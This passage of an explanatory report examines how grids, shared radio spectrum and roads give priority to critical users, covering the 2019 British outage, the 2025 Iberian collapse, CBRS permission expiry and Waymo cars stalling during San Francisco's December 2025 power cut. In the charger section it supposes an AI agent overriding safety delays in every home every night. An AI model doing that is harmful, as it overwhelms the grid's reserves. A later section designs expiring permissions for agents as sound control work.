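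Much of the disruption, however, happened to users who never lost their supply. Ipswich hospital lost power because of its own protection equipment. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) says some trains shut down and became stranded when the frequency fell because of how their onboard safety systems were configured. They blocked the lines for other trains, and rail delays continued for two days. Driverless cars blocked traffic in a similar way during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Keeping a critical service on the grid is of little use if its own equipment cannot tolerate a brief disturbance.

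Local network companies also need to wait for the grid operator's instruction before reconnecting customers. Two companies reconnected theirs early, which Ofgem said could have jeopardised the recovery. They paid £1.5 million in total.

*An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) concluded that Britain could have avoided widespread disconnection if more of the backup that the operator had paid for had responded. This backup was reserved capacity, which protects users only if it starts when needed.

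### Iberia, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time, despite the same kind of automatic shedding. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the relays in both countries had operated but could not stop the collapse.

The trouble began with voltage, which is comparable to the pressure in a water pipe and can be too high in one region while the frequency is normal everywhere. In southern Spain, the voltage rose so far that generators disconnected to avoid damage. Each loss removed equipment that helped hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The frequency fell far enough to trigger the relays only after these losses.

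By then, cutting demand could not solve the problem. It helps the frequency because the remaining generators have less to supply. But it also reduces the load on the power lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and high voltage was driving the generators off the grid. Generation was also disappearing faster than a series of small cuts could offset.

In Britain, the relays corrected a shortage with one step of disconnections. In Iberia, they responded to a symptom and could not fix the underlying problem. Customers on protected feeders got no benefit from their priority because there was no supply left to allocate. Hospitals and telephone exchanges had to rely on their own batteries and generators until power returned. Restoring the Portuguese transmission grid took until after midnight, and the Spanish one until about four in the morning.

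### Data centres that leave together

Large automated users can disrupt a grid by disconnecting suddenly as well as by demanding too much. On 10 July 2024, a faulty component on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. The utility did not disconnect any data centres, but those in the area switched to their own backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once.

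NERC's review of the incident found that the data centres' own protection equipment had disconnected them from the grid. Some of this equipment counted voltage dips and, after three within a minute, moved the computers to backup power until a person switched them back. One dip would have had little effect, but the repeated dips reached many sites with similar settings, so those sites disconnected at the same time.

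The data centres' synchronised drop in demand raised the grid's frequency and voltage, and operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. The grid stayed stable, partly because 1,500 megawatts is a small share of the eastern US grid. On a smaller grid, or with several times as many data centres, the surplus power could force generators to disconnect.

The equipment kept its owners' computers running, as intended, but put everyone else at risk as a collateral effect, even though no AI agent made the decision. It would be better to require data centres to stay connected through short dips and return in stages after longer ones than to set a priority rule, which would not have helped because nobody was competing for scarce power.

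### Putting large users first in line for cuts

In a shortage, operators would welcome a large drop in demand, provided that they could predict it. During Winter Storm Fern, ERCOT had forecast a peak of about 84,500 megawatts if nobody reduced consumption. Actual demand peaked at 75,572 megawatts, according to a monthly overview from ERCOT (2026). A separate analysis by ERCOT (2026) estimated these reductions by large customers:

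| Type of customer | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas operations | 4,200 MW |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 4,100 MW |
| Steel manufacturing | 420 MW |
| Data centres | 170 MW |
| Hydrogen and electrofuel plants | 75 MW |

Together these account for nearly all of the difference, but its cause is still uncertain. ERCOT had earlier pointed to milder weather and closed schools and businesses, and the analysis did not include their effect. Some of the oil and gas sites may also have stopped because of the cold rather than to help the grid.

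Cryptocurrency miners can pause at almost no cost beyond lost income, and they have good reason to when power is expensive. Data centres have customers waiting for results, so they reduced their demand by only a twenty-fourth as much as miners did. A grid operator who counts on voluntary cuts from AI data centres because miners made them could get much less than planned.

Texas can now force large sites to draw less power from the grid. Senate Bill 6, which the state passed in 2025, covers sites that demand 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them remotely during load shedding, unless they count as critical. When an emergency is approaching, ERCOT can also require large sites with substantial backup generators to run them or to reduce demand.

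Disconnecting data centres can shorten rotating outages for homes. In the earlier example with 35 protected feeders, 40 feeders took turns so that 20 were always off, and each was dark for 12 hours a day. If data centres accounted for 8 of the 20 units of cuts, only 12 feeders would have to be off at a time, and each would be dark for about 7 hours a day. Data centres can also cope with losing grid power better than homes can, since most have backup generators. But new data centres add to demand. If they caused those 8 units of shortage, disconnecting them only leaves households where they would have been had the data centres not been built.

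The law's disconnection rule also leaves out sites that connected earlier. By January 2026, ERCOT had approved 8,786 megawatts of large new loads but had observed at most 3,977 megawatts of demand from them. Proposed projects totalled about 232,500 megawatts, three times the grid's January peak, though many may never be built.

The exemption for critical sites will be hard to apply to data centres, because one building may run a hospital's records, an emergency dispatch system and an advertising business. Exempting the building would protect all three, just as one critical customer on a feeder protects everyone else on the line. A utility that sees only the building's total demand cannot separate these uses, but the data centre's operator could pause work that can wait, such as training an AI model, and keep the hospital's records online. The utility could therefore order the data centre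 to cut its demand by, say, 60%, let the operator choose what to pause, and disconnect the whole building if it fails to comply.

### Random delays for car chargers

Electric cars pose the opposite problem to the Virginia data centres, because many may start drawing power at the same moment. Cheaper overnight electricity gives every owner the same reason to start charging as soon as the price drops. The owners and their software do not need to communicate for this to happen, and neither did the agents that crowded onto one road in the laboratory.

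Suppose 100,000 cars are waiting for a price cut at midnight, and each charger draws 7 kilowatts. At midnight, demand jumps by

100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW

which is about 70% of the fast backup that Britain's grid operator held on the day of the 2019 power cut. That backup is there for failing power stations, and the jump could exhaust most of it before anything had broken.

Since 2022, British regulations have required new home and workplace electric vehicle chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before changing how much power they draw. If 100,000 chargers spread their starts evenly over ten minutes, about 10,000 start each minute, and demand rises by about 70 megawatts a minute. Power stations and batteries can match that rise without emergency backup. The delay also applies when chargers stop, so a price increase does not cut demand by 700 megawatts at once.

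The method is much like the random timers that mobile phones use when a network restricts access. Each device draws its own random delay, so the method doesn't rely on a control path that could fail. The delay has little effect on the owner, since a car that needs six hours to charge finishes at most ten minutes late. The charger itself also applies the rule, whatever software decides when to charge.

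The random delay does not reduce total demand, however. At ten past midnight, the chargers draw the same 700 megawatts as they would have without the delay. If the grid can supply only 400, somebody still has to cut off the other 300 or make the cars take turns. After a blackout, random delays can stop every charger from returning in the first second, but they do not give the grid enough power for all of them.

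Owners can override the delay, for example when they need to leave soon. This is harmless while a few people do it by hand. But an AI agent with access to the owner's charging app could override it every night because it was told to charge the car as early as possible in the cheap period. If a popular agent did this in all 100,000 homes, the full jump in demand at midnight would return. Manufacturers could limit how often a charger accepts an override. Owners could still use it when they were in a hurry, and the charger wouldn't need to determine whether a person or an agent had requested it.

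## Clearing shared radio spectrum for protected users

Wifi equipment in the 5 GHz band must listen for radar and leave the channel when it detects any. Regulators rely on the equipment to do this itself, just as British car chargers apply their random delay without anyone checking each night. In the 3.5 GHz band, US regulators instead allow a transmitter to operate only while a central database keeps renewing its permission.

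### Three tiers in one band

The 3.5 GHz arrangement is called the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) and covers frequencies from 3550 to 3700 MHz. Its rules, in eCFR's *Part 96—Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), create three tiers:

1. Incumbents, which are mainly naval radars and some satellite ground stations
2. Priority licence holders, each with the right to a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years
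3. General users, who pay nothing for the spectrum and have no protection from the other tiers or from each other

Each tier must avoid interfering with those above it. The FCC can issue at most seven priority licences in a county, which together take up 70 of the band's 150 MHz. General users can also use a licensed channel wherever its holder is not using it. If a licence holder's transmitter has no contact with the database for seven days, it no longer counts as in use and loses its protected area. On FirstNet, by contrast, people kept their priority until somebody removed it.

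By May 2026 the band had more than 440,000 transmitters, most of them in the general tier, according to Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert*. They serve rural internet customers, factories, airports and schools. A user's tier depends on its legal rights, so a water company in the general tier ranks below a licence holder whose customers are watching films.

### How a transmitter gets permission

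Before transmitting, a CBRS device must register its location, antenna height, serial number and owner's contact details with a database called a spectrum access system. Private companies run these databases with the FCC's approval. The database checks that the FCC has certified that type of device. The device then requests a channel, which the database can grant.

Even then, the transmitter must stay silent until it completes its first check-in, or "heartbeat", according to the Wireless Innovation Forum's *Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016), an industry standard. Each successful check-in brings a reply with an expiry time. If no new reply arrives before that time, the transmitter must switch off within 60 seconds.

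Sensors near the coast detect naval radar. Private operators also run these sensors, and the rules forbid connecting them to military systems or using them to store information about ships' movements. A ship therefore gets priority by using its radar, without needing a PIN, appearing on a list or announcing its location. To claim that priority falsely, someone would have to imitate a radar signal.

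### One detection, from sensor to silence

Suppose a sensor reports a radar at 12:00:00. A transmitter on the same channel checks in once a minute. It last checked in at 11:59:50, and the reply extended its permission to transmit by 240 seconds, to 12:03:50.

1. At 12:00:00 the database learns of the radar and works out which transmitters could interfere with it. It now has 300 seconds to confirm that each of them has stopped or moved to a free channel.
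2. At 12:00:50 the transmitter checks in. The database replies that it has suspended the grant with immediate effect, and may suggest another channel.
3. By 12:01:50 the transmitter must be off. The phones and modems it serves must stop within 10 seconds of its instruction.

Now suppose that a digger cuts the transmitter's internet cable at 12:00:10, so the order never arrives. The permission still runs out at 12:03:50, and the transmitter must be off by 12:04:50, which is 290 seconds after the report. In the worst case, the database renews the permission just before it hears of the radar, and the transmitter has until 12:05:00:

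longest time to silence = length of permission + time to switch off = 240 + 60 = 300 seconds

The database can therefore treat the transmitter as off without receiving confirmation from it. The phones and modems also stop, because they may operate only while they can receive an authorisation signal from the transmitter.

This is a fail-safe, meaning that a fault leaves the priority user protected. Many of the systems described earlier lack one. For example, a base station that cannot recognise a firefighter treats them as an ordinary customer, so the firefighter loses priority.

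The 300 seconds start when the sensor reports the radar, so any delay in detecting it adds to the total wait. Five minutes may be acceptable for a ship, which travels less than 5 kilometres in that time at 30 knots. An ambulance at 60 kilometres an hour would travel 5 kilometres, and might well have reached the patient before the last device vacated the channel.

Shorter permissions would clear the band faster but require more messages. Each grant has its own check-in, and there were 1.3 million grants in May 2026.

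| Every grant renews once every | Check-ins per second, all databases together |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 15 |
| 240 seconds | 5,400 |
| 10 seconds | 130,000 |

*A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examines what happens when one database must serve too many transmitters, assuming it can handle 40 or 60 requests a second. At 40 a second, it can keep up with at most 2,400 grants that renew once a minute. Beyond that, some renewals fail, and transmitters may have to stop transmitting even with no radar in the area.

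### When the sensors lose power

If a sensor cannot determine whether a radar is operating, the rules require the system to act as if one is. Transmitters that could interfere must then change channel or stop. This protects the Navy, but a storm that cuts power to a coastal sensor can disconnect people nearby when they most need to communicate.

In April 2026 Typhoon Sinlaku threatened the radar sensors on Guam. Federated Wireless, which runs both sensors and a database, warned that power cuts could affect about 2,000 transmitters and disconnect thousands of customers, according to the FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026). Some of those customers would need service to help restore water and electricity. The FCC let the company treat the area as free of radar while its sensors were cut off. It adopted the order on 15 April, the day after the typhoon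 was forecast to make landfall.

In September the FCC granted a similar waiver for Hurricane Lowell in Hawaii, where about 500 transmitters were at risk. That order cites 18 earlier orders since September 2022. Another FCC (2026) waiver covered six protection areas on the East Coast during Winter Storm Fern.

Each waiver reverses the default by letting transmitters continue unless the FCC, the Department of War or NTIA reports that the area needs protection. The sensor operator must then activate that protection immediately. A ship's priority therefore depends on one of these agencies sending a report during a storm. The Guam and Hawaii waivers limited that risk by ending after about two weeks, or sooner if power and communications returned to the sensors.

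So many waivers suggest the rule for failed sensors is too blunt. Backup power and a second communications link at each sensor would address the cause, though not every sensor would survive a typhoon. The FCC could also write the waiver's conditions into the rules, so that nobody has to apply for one as a storm approaches.

### When a database fails or closes

If a database stops replying, all the transmitters that depend on it, wherever they are, must stop transmitting when their current permissions expire. With 240-second permissions, even a ten-minute fault would stop them all.

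Regulators reduced this burden by matching the length of permission to the risk of interference. *NTIA supports longer reauthorization periods for CBRS devices* (Hill, 2023) reports that in 2023 NTIA supported 24-hour permissions for transmitters outside the coastal areas where they could disturb naval radar, and for those inside these areas that used the top 50 MHz of the band. Only transmitters inside these areas on the lower 100 MHz still had to renew within 300 seconds.

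At the time, 45% of transmitters were in counties that were part of the protected areas. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Evolution of CBRS Webinar* (2024) describes a further change, which shrank the area subject to interruption by as much as 98%. The new calculations no longer assume that every device always transmits at full power, and they account for buildings and foliage that block signals. According to New America's *CBRS 2.0 FAQ*, industry and federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, agreed on the changes.

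Most transmitters can therefore survive a short database fault, but they increasingly depend on one company. Federated Wireless had about 85% of the market in June 2026, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). If that share applies to transmitters, about 375,000 of them depend on Federated.

Google, one of six companies the FCC had authorised to run a database, will close its own on 10 June 2027. Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement* tells customers to move to another provider before then. Federated has warned that a rush of last-minute requests could interrupt service. Federated stands to gain from customers who switch early, but its warning is reasonable because a shared deadline can easily lead many customers to switch at once.

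### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The rules changed little in these two years. In February 2026, the text on CustomsMobile (2015) still included an opening section on which tier must yield to which. By June, the official text listed that section as "reserved", meaning empty. The removal appears to make little practical difference because later sections contain the same duties. The sections on time limits and sensors show no amendment since 2016.

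The FCC proposed revising the CBRS rules in 2024. Mobile carriers argue that the band is underused and would prefer exclusive licences at higher power (Neenan, 2026, *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*). In October 2026, supporters of CBRS still feared an auction or higher power limits (Neenan, 2026, *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*). Either change would matter most to general users, because they have no licence to defend.

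### Listening for radar at 5 GHz

Wifi routers and outdoor internet links share parts of the 5 GHz band with military and weather radars. They use dynamic frequency selection, in which each device looks for radar itself. US rules set these limits:

1. Before it uses a channel, the device listens for 60 seconds.
2. While it operates, it keeps listening.
3. If it detects a radar, it may send normal traffic for at most another 200 milliseconds. It can then send brief control signals, for example to tell connected devices to move, but everything must stop within 10 seconds.
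4. It stays off the channel for at least 30 minutes.

This is much faster than CBRS and far cheaper to run. It needs no register, coastal sensors or internet connection, and there is no central database whose failure could stop every device from transmitting. Its weakness is that a device may transmit whenever it detects no protected user, so one with a broken detector could interfere with a protected user it failed to detect.

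| What goes wrong | Central permission (3.5 GHz) | Self-policing (5 GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| The device loses its internet connection | It stops when its permission expires | It keeps checking for radar |
| The radar detector fails | Transmitters nearby move or stop | The device may transmit over the radar |
| An installer leaves out the setup | The device gets no permission | The device may transmit without checking |
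| Someone alters the software | The device may ignore the expiry | The device may ignore the radar |

Operators of outdoor links also have a reason to switch off radar detection. Doing so frees more channels and spares their customers an interruption whenever a device detects a radar or mistakes something else for one.

### Interference with airport weather radars

About 45 airports in the United States have a terminal Doppler weather radar, which detects sudden downdraughts and shifts in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the runway. These radars operate between 5600 and 5650 MHz. In 2009 aviation officials found that wireless equipment was interfering with the radar at San Juan, Puerto Rico. Such interference can appear on the display as a bright wedge that hides the weather in that direction.

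In July 2010 the FCC told manufacturers and operators that the radar interference generally came from a few transmitters at each location. Wireless internet providers had installed them outdoors and high up, in direct view of the radar. Investigators found equipment with radar detection missing or switched off.

In 2013 the FCC proposed a $202,000 fine against Towerstream, an internet provider, over interference with weather radars in New York and Florida. In 2020 it proposed fines of $25,000 each against three providers in Puerto Rico: Boom Solutions, Integra Wireless and WinPR. Those cases involved the San Juan radar, where officials had first found interference 11 years earlier.

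The vast majority of 5 GHz devices caused no such trouble, but high compliance is not enough when one badly placed transmitter can block a radar's view of part of the sky. By contrast, when a mobile network bars phones from connecting, a single phone that ignores the rule adds only one more request. Enforcement is also slow without a register of transmitters, because investigators have to trace each signal to a rooftop or tower. In the CBRS band, the FCC can use a database to confirm that the transmitters in an area have shut down.

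Since 2014 the FCC has required manufacturers to protect the software in 5 GHz equipment against unauthorised changes. Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) equipment needs the same protection, because the transmitter itself carries out the order to stop transmitting. Requiring central permission to transmit therefore protects much better against faults and careless installation than against an owner who deliberately alters the device.

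### False entries in the television database

A central database also needs its devices' locations. The United States learned this from an earlier system for unused television channels, often called white spaces. A device reports its location to a database, which returns the channels that no nearby station is using. Fixed devices have to check the database at least once a day.

In March 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters, which represents television and radio stations, told the FCC that more than a third of the fixed devices in the databases had plainly inaccurate entries, some with made-up names and contact details. The association wanted to protect its members' channels, and some of the entries may have been left over from tests, but the databases had still accepted them.

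Installers could previously type in a fixed white-space device's coordinates by hand. In 2019 the FCC required these devices to determine their own location, for example by satellite positioning.

CBRS still allows manual entry of locations for professionally installed transmitters. Higher-power transmitters, which make up most of the network, must be professionally installed, so many CBRS locations may depend on what an installer entered. Training makes mistakes less likely, but if the record placed a coastal transmitter 200 kilometres inland, the database could give it 24-hour permission and never order it to make way for a ship. The fail-safe would not help, because each check-in would succeed.

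Transmitters that owners install themselves must determine their own position. If they move more than 50 metres, they must report it within 60 seconds. This rule suits anything that moves, including vehicles and robots.

### What expiring permission would require of AI agents

Permission that expires unless renewed does not depend on an agent's goodwill, as long as something other than the agent enforces the expiry. Enforcement is easier online than on the radio, because a booking service can refuse every request that lacks a current permission, while nobody can stop an altered transmitter from sending a signal. In a robot or a car, a separate controller that the agent cannot change would have to enforce the expiry.

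CBRS shows what such a system would demand:

- **Registration.** Each agent needs an identity that it cannot invent, and an owner whom the operator can contact. Otherwise an agent that loses its permission can return under another name.
- **Location.** The operator has to know which agents are in the way. For a vehicle, that means its position on the road. For a software agent, it means the server, queue or account it is using. A register of this kind would also reveal a great deal about the agents' owners, so it should keep no more than it needs, much as CBRS sensors may not store ships' movements.
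- **A constant connection.** An agent that cannot renew has to stop, even if nobody needs the resource. The shorter the permission, the sooner a critical user gets through, but the more often a brief network fault interrupts harmless work.

Operators could vary how long each permission lasts, as CBRS does. An agent might get a day on a server with plenty of spare capacity and ten seconds on one that handles emergency requests. Operators would also need several independent systems to grant renewals, because a fault in a single system could stop every agent at once.

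Stopping an agent must also free the resource it was using. A transmitter that stops sending leaves its channel empty, and a paused program can release its processor, but a driverless car that stops where its permission runs out still blocks the lane. An order to clear an area therefore has to give the car time to leave and somewhere to go.

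## Emergency vehicles and driverless cars on the same roads

An ambulance driver relies on other drivers to hear the siren and pull over. At a busy junction, cars waiting at a red light may have nowhere to go, so many cities let emergency vehicles change the lights through traffic-signal preemption. This takes green time from one stream of traffic and gives it to another, much as a FirstNet base station takes capacity from a shopper and gives it to a firefighter. Unlike the base station, which can end a connection by itself, preemption works only if the cars in front of the ambulance drive off when the light turns green.

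### How an ambulance gets a green light

The usual sequence has five steps:

1. A transmitter on the ambulance sends a request. Older ones flash infrared light at a set rate, and newer ones send the vehicle's position, speed and heading by radio.
2. A receiver at the junction passes the request to the signal controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet.
3. The controller ends the green for crossing traffic. It may cut a green or walk signal short, but it keeps the full yellow and the brief all-red pause, because drivers already in the junction need that time to get out.
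4. It holds a green for the ambulance until the vehicle has passed or a time limit expires.
5. It returns to the normal cycle.

An ambulance has to request a green light well before it reaches the junction. Suppose pedestrians crossing its path need another 12 seconds, and the yellow and all-red phases take 6 more. The light turns green 18 seconds after the request, and at 50 kilometres an hour the ambulance covers 250 metres in that time. If ten cars are waiting in its lane and one moves off every 2 seconds, clearing them takes another 20 seconds, so the request has to come from about 530 metres away. If the ambulance then turns off before the junction, the request will have stopped the cross traffic unnecessarily.

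At traffic signals near a railway crossing, trains outrank everything else, because they cannot stop in time and cars queuing at the signal may be standing on the tracks. Emergency vehicles rank next. Buses usually get lower priority, such as a green light that lasts a few seconds longer. When two fire engines approach on crossing streets, controllers commonly serve whichever request arrived first. The other engine faces a red light, so some junctions have a small white lamp that shows the drivers which request succeeded.

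Busier junctions take longer to recover from preemption. Suppose a side street gets one green a minute, which lets 12.5 cars through on average, and 10 cars arrive each minute. If preemption costs the street one green, 10 extra cars are left waiting. Each later green can clear 2.5 of them, so the queue returns to normal after 4 minutes. With 12 arrivals a minute, the lost green leaves 12 extra cars and each later green clears only 0.5 of them, so recovery takes 24 minutes. If emergency vehicles pass every 20 minutes, the queue at this higher arrival rate never returns to normal.

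In 2006 the Federal Highway Administration, the US roads agency, published a review of several cities' results. Emergency vehicles in Fairfax County, Virginia, saved 30 to 45 seconds at each junction on one busy highway. In Plano, Texas, crashes involving emergency vehicles at junctions fell from an average of 2.3 a year to less than one every five years. The size of Plano's improvement is uncertain because such crashes are rare and the city had no comparison group. It is plausible that green lights helped, though, since a fire engine with a green light no longer has to cross moving traffic.

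Anyone who can imitate an emergency vehicle's request can also get a green light. The early infrared systems responded to any light flashing at the right rate, and sellers offered copies of the transmitter to ordinary drivers. Congress made unauthorised use a crime in 2005. The technical remedy is to put an identifying code in the flashes, or a digital signature in the radio message, and have the controller check it against a list of authorised transmitters, which someone must update when transmitters are stolen.

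### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Preemption can turn a traffic light green for an ambulance only if the signal is working. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's account of a later public hearing. Traffic lights went dark across the city, as did any preemption equipment.

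Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before moving. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the dark signals led so many cars to send requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in place, some in the middle of junctions.

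SFCTA reports that at least three stalled Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The number of cars that stalled is uncertain. SFCTA puts it at over 1,500, but *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at the hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. If both figures come from the same data, the number of cars may be lower, because one car can stop several times. Long stops were common either way. If most of them happened at dark signals, the fleet made about one long stop for every four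 or five signals it crossed, although some cars may have been stuck in traffic.

Staff and first responders had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to The Voice SF, the department's director told the hearing that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The cars could not get instructions from Waymo, and the city could not get through to ask the company to move them.

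### How a backlog of requests grows

Waymo did not tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car or how long its cars obstructed traffic. The following numbers are therefore invented, but they show how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose the helpers can clear 80 requests a minute and 200 arrive. The backlog grows by 120 a minute, so after ten minutes

(200 − 80) × 10 = 1,200

requests are waiting. At 80 a minute, a new request takes 1,200/80 = 15 minutes to reach a helper. Every further minute of the surge adds another minute and a half to the wait. Even if arrivals then fall to 20 a minute, the helpers need 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

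| Change | Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 15 min |
| Twice as many helpers | 400 | 2.5 min |
| Half as many requests | 200 | 2.5 min |
| Both | No lasting backlog | Short |

The model overstates the backlog in a very long surge, because a car already waiting does not send new requests. The actual backlog stops growing once most of the fleet is standing still.

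Queue priority would help the most urgent cases. If two requests a minute concern cars blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, and helpers answer those first, those requests take up 2.5% of the helpers' time and hardly wait. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system of this kind. However, the company has to know which cars are in the way. Much of that information comes from responders who call the hotline, so the hotline needs staff who remain available during the surge.

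Waymo also reduced the number of requests. Its product director told the hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to consult anyone at a dark signal. This is the better fix because the cars don't have to wait in a queue for an answer. However, nobody checks the car's decision, and the notice has to reach the cars over a mobile network that may also be short of power.

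Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected everything the remote workers proposed. He also suggested that requests for help might have exceeded the capacity to handle them, which Waymo's account supports. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A helper who answers the oldest request first may therefore free a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting for help. Starting at the front of the jam would be faster, but that requires software that treats the cars as a group.

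### Two minutes to give an order

California had already passed a law on how driverless cars and emergency crews should interact. Assembly Bill 1777, from 2024, took effect on 1 July 2026. Its text, on FindLaw, imposes these duties on companies whose cars have no human driver aboard:

- A person must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds and must be able to stop a car, make it move as an official directs or let the official move it.
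- Each car must have a voice link that connects an official beside it to such a person within 30 seconds.
- If the car has controls for moving it by hand, police and firefighters must be able to use them.
- When an official marks an area that cars should leave or avoid, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes.

An official can mark the area with as little as a street address, and must state how long the order initially lasts. The official does not need special equipment in each car or a priority request at each junction.

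Under the 30-second limit, the 53-minute wait would have been a violation. To meet the limit during a citywide emergency, a company needs enough staff for the busiest hour, when responders and cars all need help at once.

The two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, not clearing the road. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement by the state agency that licenses the cars, describes a stronger duty: any car already inside the area "must exit", and the agency may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the restriction. But the regulation itself is narrower. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency agreed with commenters that the draft went beyond the law, and reworded the definition to match the statute, so that the company must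 direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

Suppose a fire crew marks off four blocks at noon, with 20 of a company's driverless cars inside (the numbers are invented). The company tells the cars to leave at 12:01. Fourteen drive out within three minutes, but four are blocked by other traffic, one has a flat battery and one has lost its mobile connection. The company has met the two-minute deadline for sending the instruction, but six cars are still inside.

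A CBRS transmitter that loses contact can safely stop transmitting, but a car that stops may block the way. The car would have to get out of the way without help before waiting for instructions, for example by pulling into a side street or against the kerb. It can do this only if there is a gap to pull into.

Smith has argued for a minimum standard here. Under the engineering standard J3016, a "level 4" car must reach a safe state by itself when it cannot continue, while a "level 3" car may rely on a human to take over. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a moving lane, in a way a human driver would not, until a remote worker helps arguably belongs in level 3. The classification could matter to regulators, since a car without a driver has nobody inside to take over.

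An order to avoid an area should work better than an order to leave it. A car that has not yet entered still has other routes and needs only a message to stay out, while a car already inside needs a clear road to leave. But an order to avoid an area can cause a new problem if the whole fleet takes the same detour, as the agents in the two-road experiment might have done. The company controls all its cars, so it could prevent this by assigning them to different streets.

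### What has happened since the law took effect

No public figures yet show how many cars leave a marked area or how quickly. The closest evidence comes from before the law took effect. A deputy fire chief told the hearing that during the December outage, a Waymo car drove into an emergency scene inside an area it should have avoided, and a firefighter had to leave his work to deal with it. It is unclear whether the instruction failed to reach the car or the car failed to follow it.

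Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in another San Francisco traffic jam following the 4 July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The report mentions no order to clear the area, so the jam did not test the law. But it shows one way such an order can fail, because a car with an empty battery cannot drive away. Cars could keep a reserve of charge for this purpose, much as grid operators keep spare generation.

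Waymo was only partly responsible for San Francisco's July 4th traffic problems. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) points out that more people than expected had come to the city, many in their own cars. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for several key obstructions. But the mayor also wanted changes and asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

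In the same week, the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*. KFBK News Radio reported in *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) that the regulator wanted changes by the end of July. A month is long enough to change software or staffing, but probably not to redesign how a car behaves when it loses contact.

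Later that month, a member of Congress from the San Francisco area introduced a bill that would require a 24-hour hotline and digital no-entry zones nationwide. Waymo supports it. San Francisco's fire chief said much of this was already in place locally, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The bill would therefore help other cities more than San Francisco. Texas has also tightened its rules after similar incidents and will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

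### A fine after thirty minutes

California went further with Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Courts will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). City and county lawyers can bring these cases, and the fine goes to the city or county that sues.

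Thirty minutes is a long threshold for an emergency. The ambulance that waited 40 minutes in December would have counted, but a 25-minute delay would not, even if the patient died. In August 2025, a driverless car was stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into it and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. That delay was so close to the threshold that a minute or two could determine whether a case like it led to a fine.

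An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, was stricter. It gave companies 5 minutes to clear certain obstructions if the car could still drive and 30 minutes if it needed staff or a tow truck. That distinction made sense because a car that can drive should not need half an hour to move.

Requiring a minimum number of remote workers for each fleet would be a safeguard in the backlog model. If each request takes a worker one minute, clearing 80 requests a minute requires 80 workers. A law requiring one worker for every five cars, for example, would give a fleet of 1,000 cars 200 workers, just enough to keep up with 200 requests a minute.

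The final law requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Extra network capacity does not shorten the queue unless there are also people to answer. The law's other duties are more promising. When many cars fail at once, the company must immediately tell local emergency dispatchers where the cars are and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely. Dispatchers could then route an ambulance around the blockage even if no car moves.

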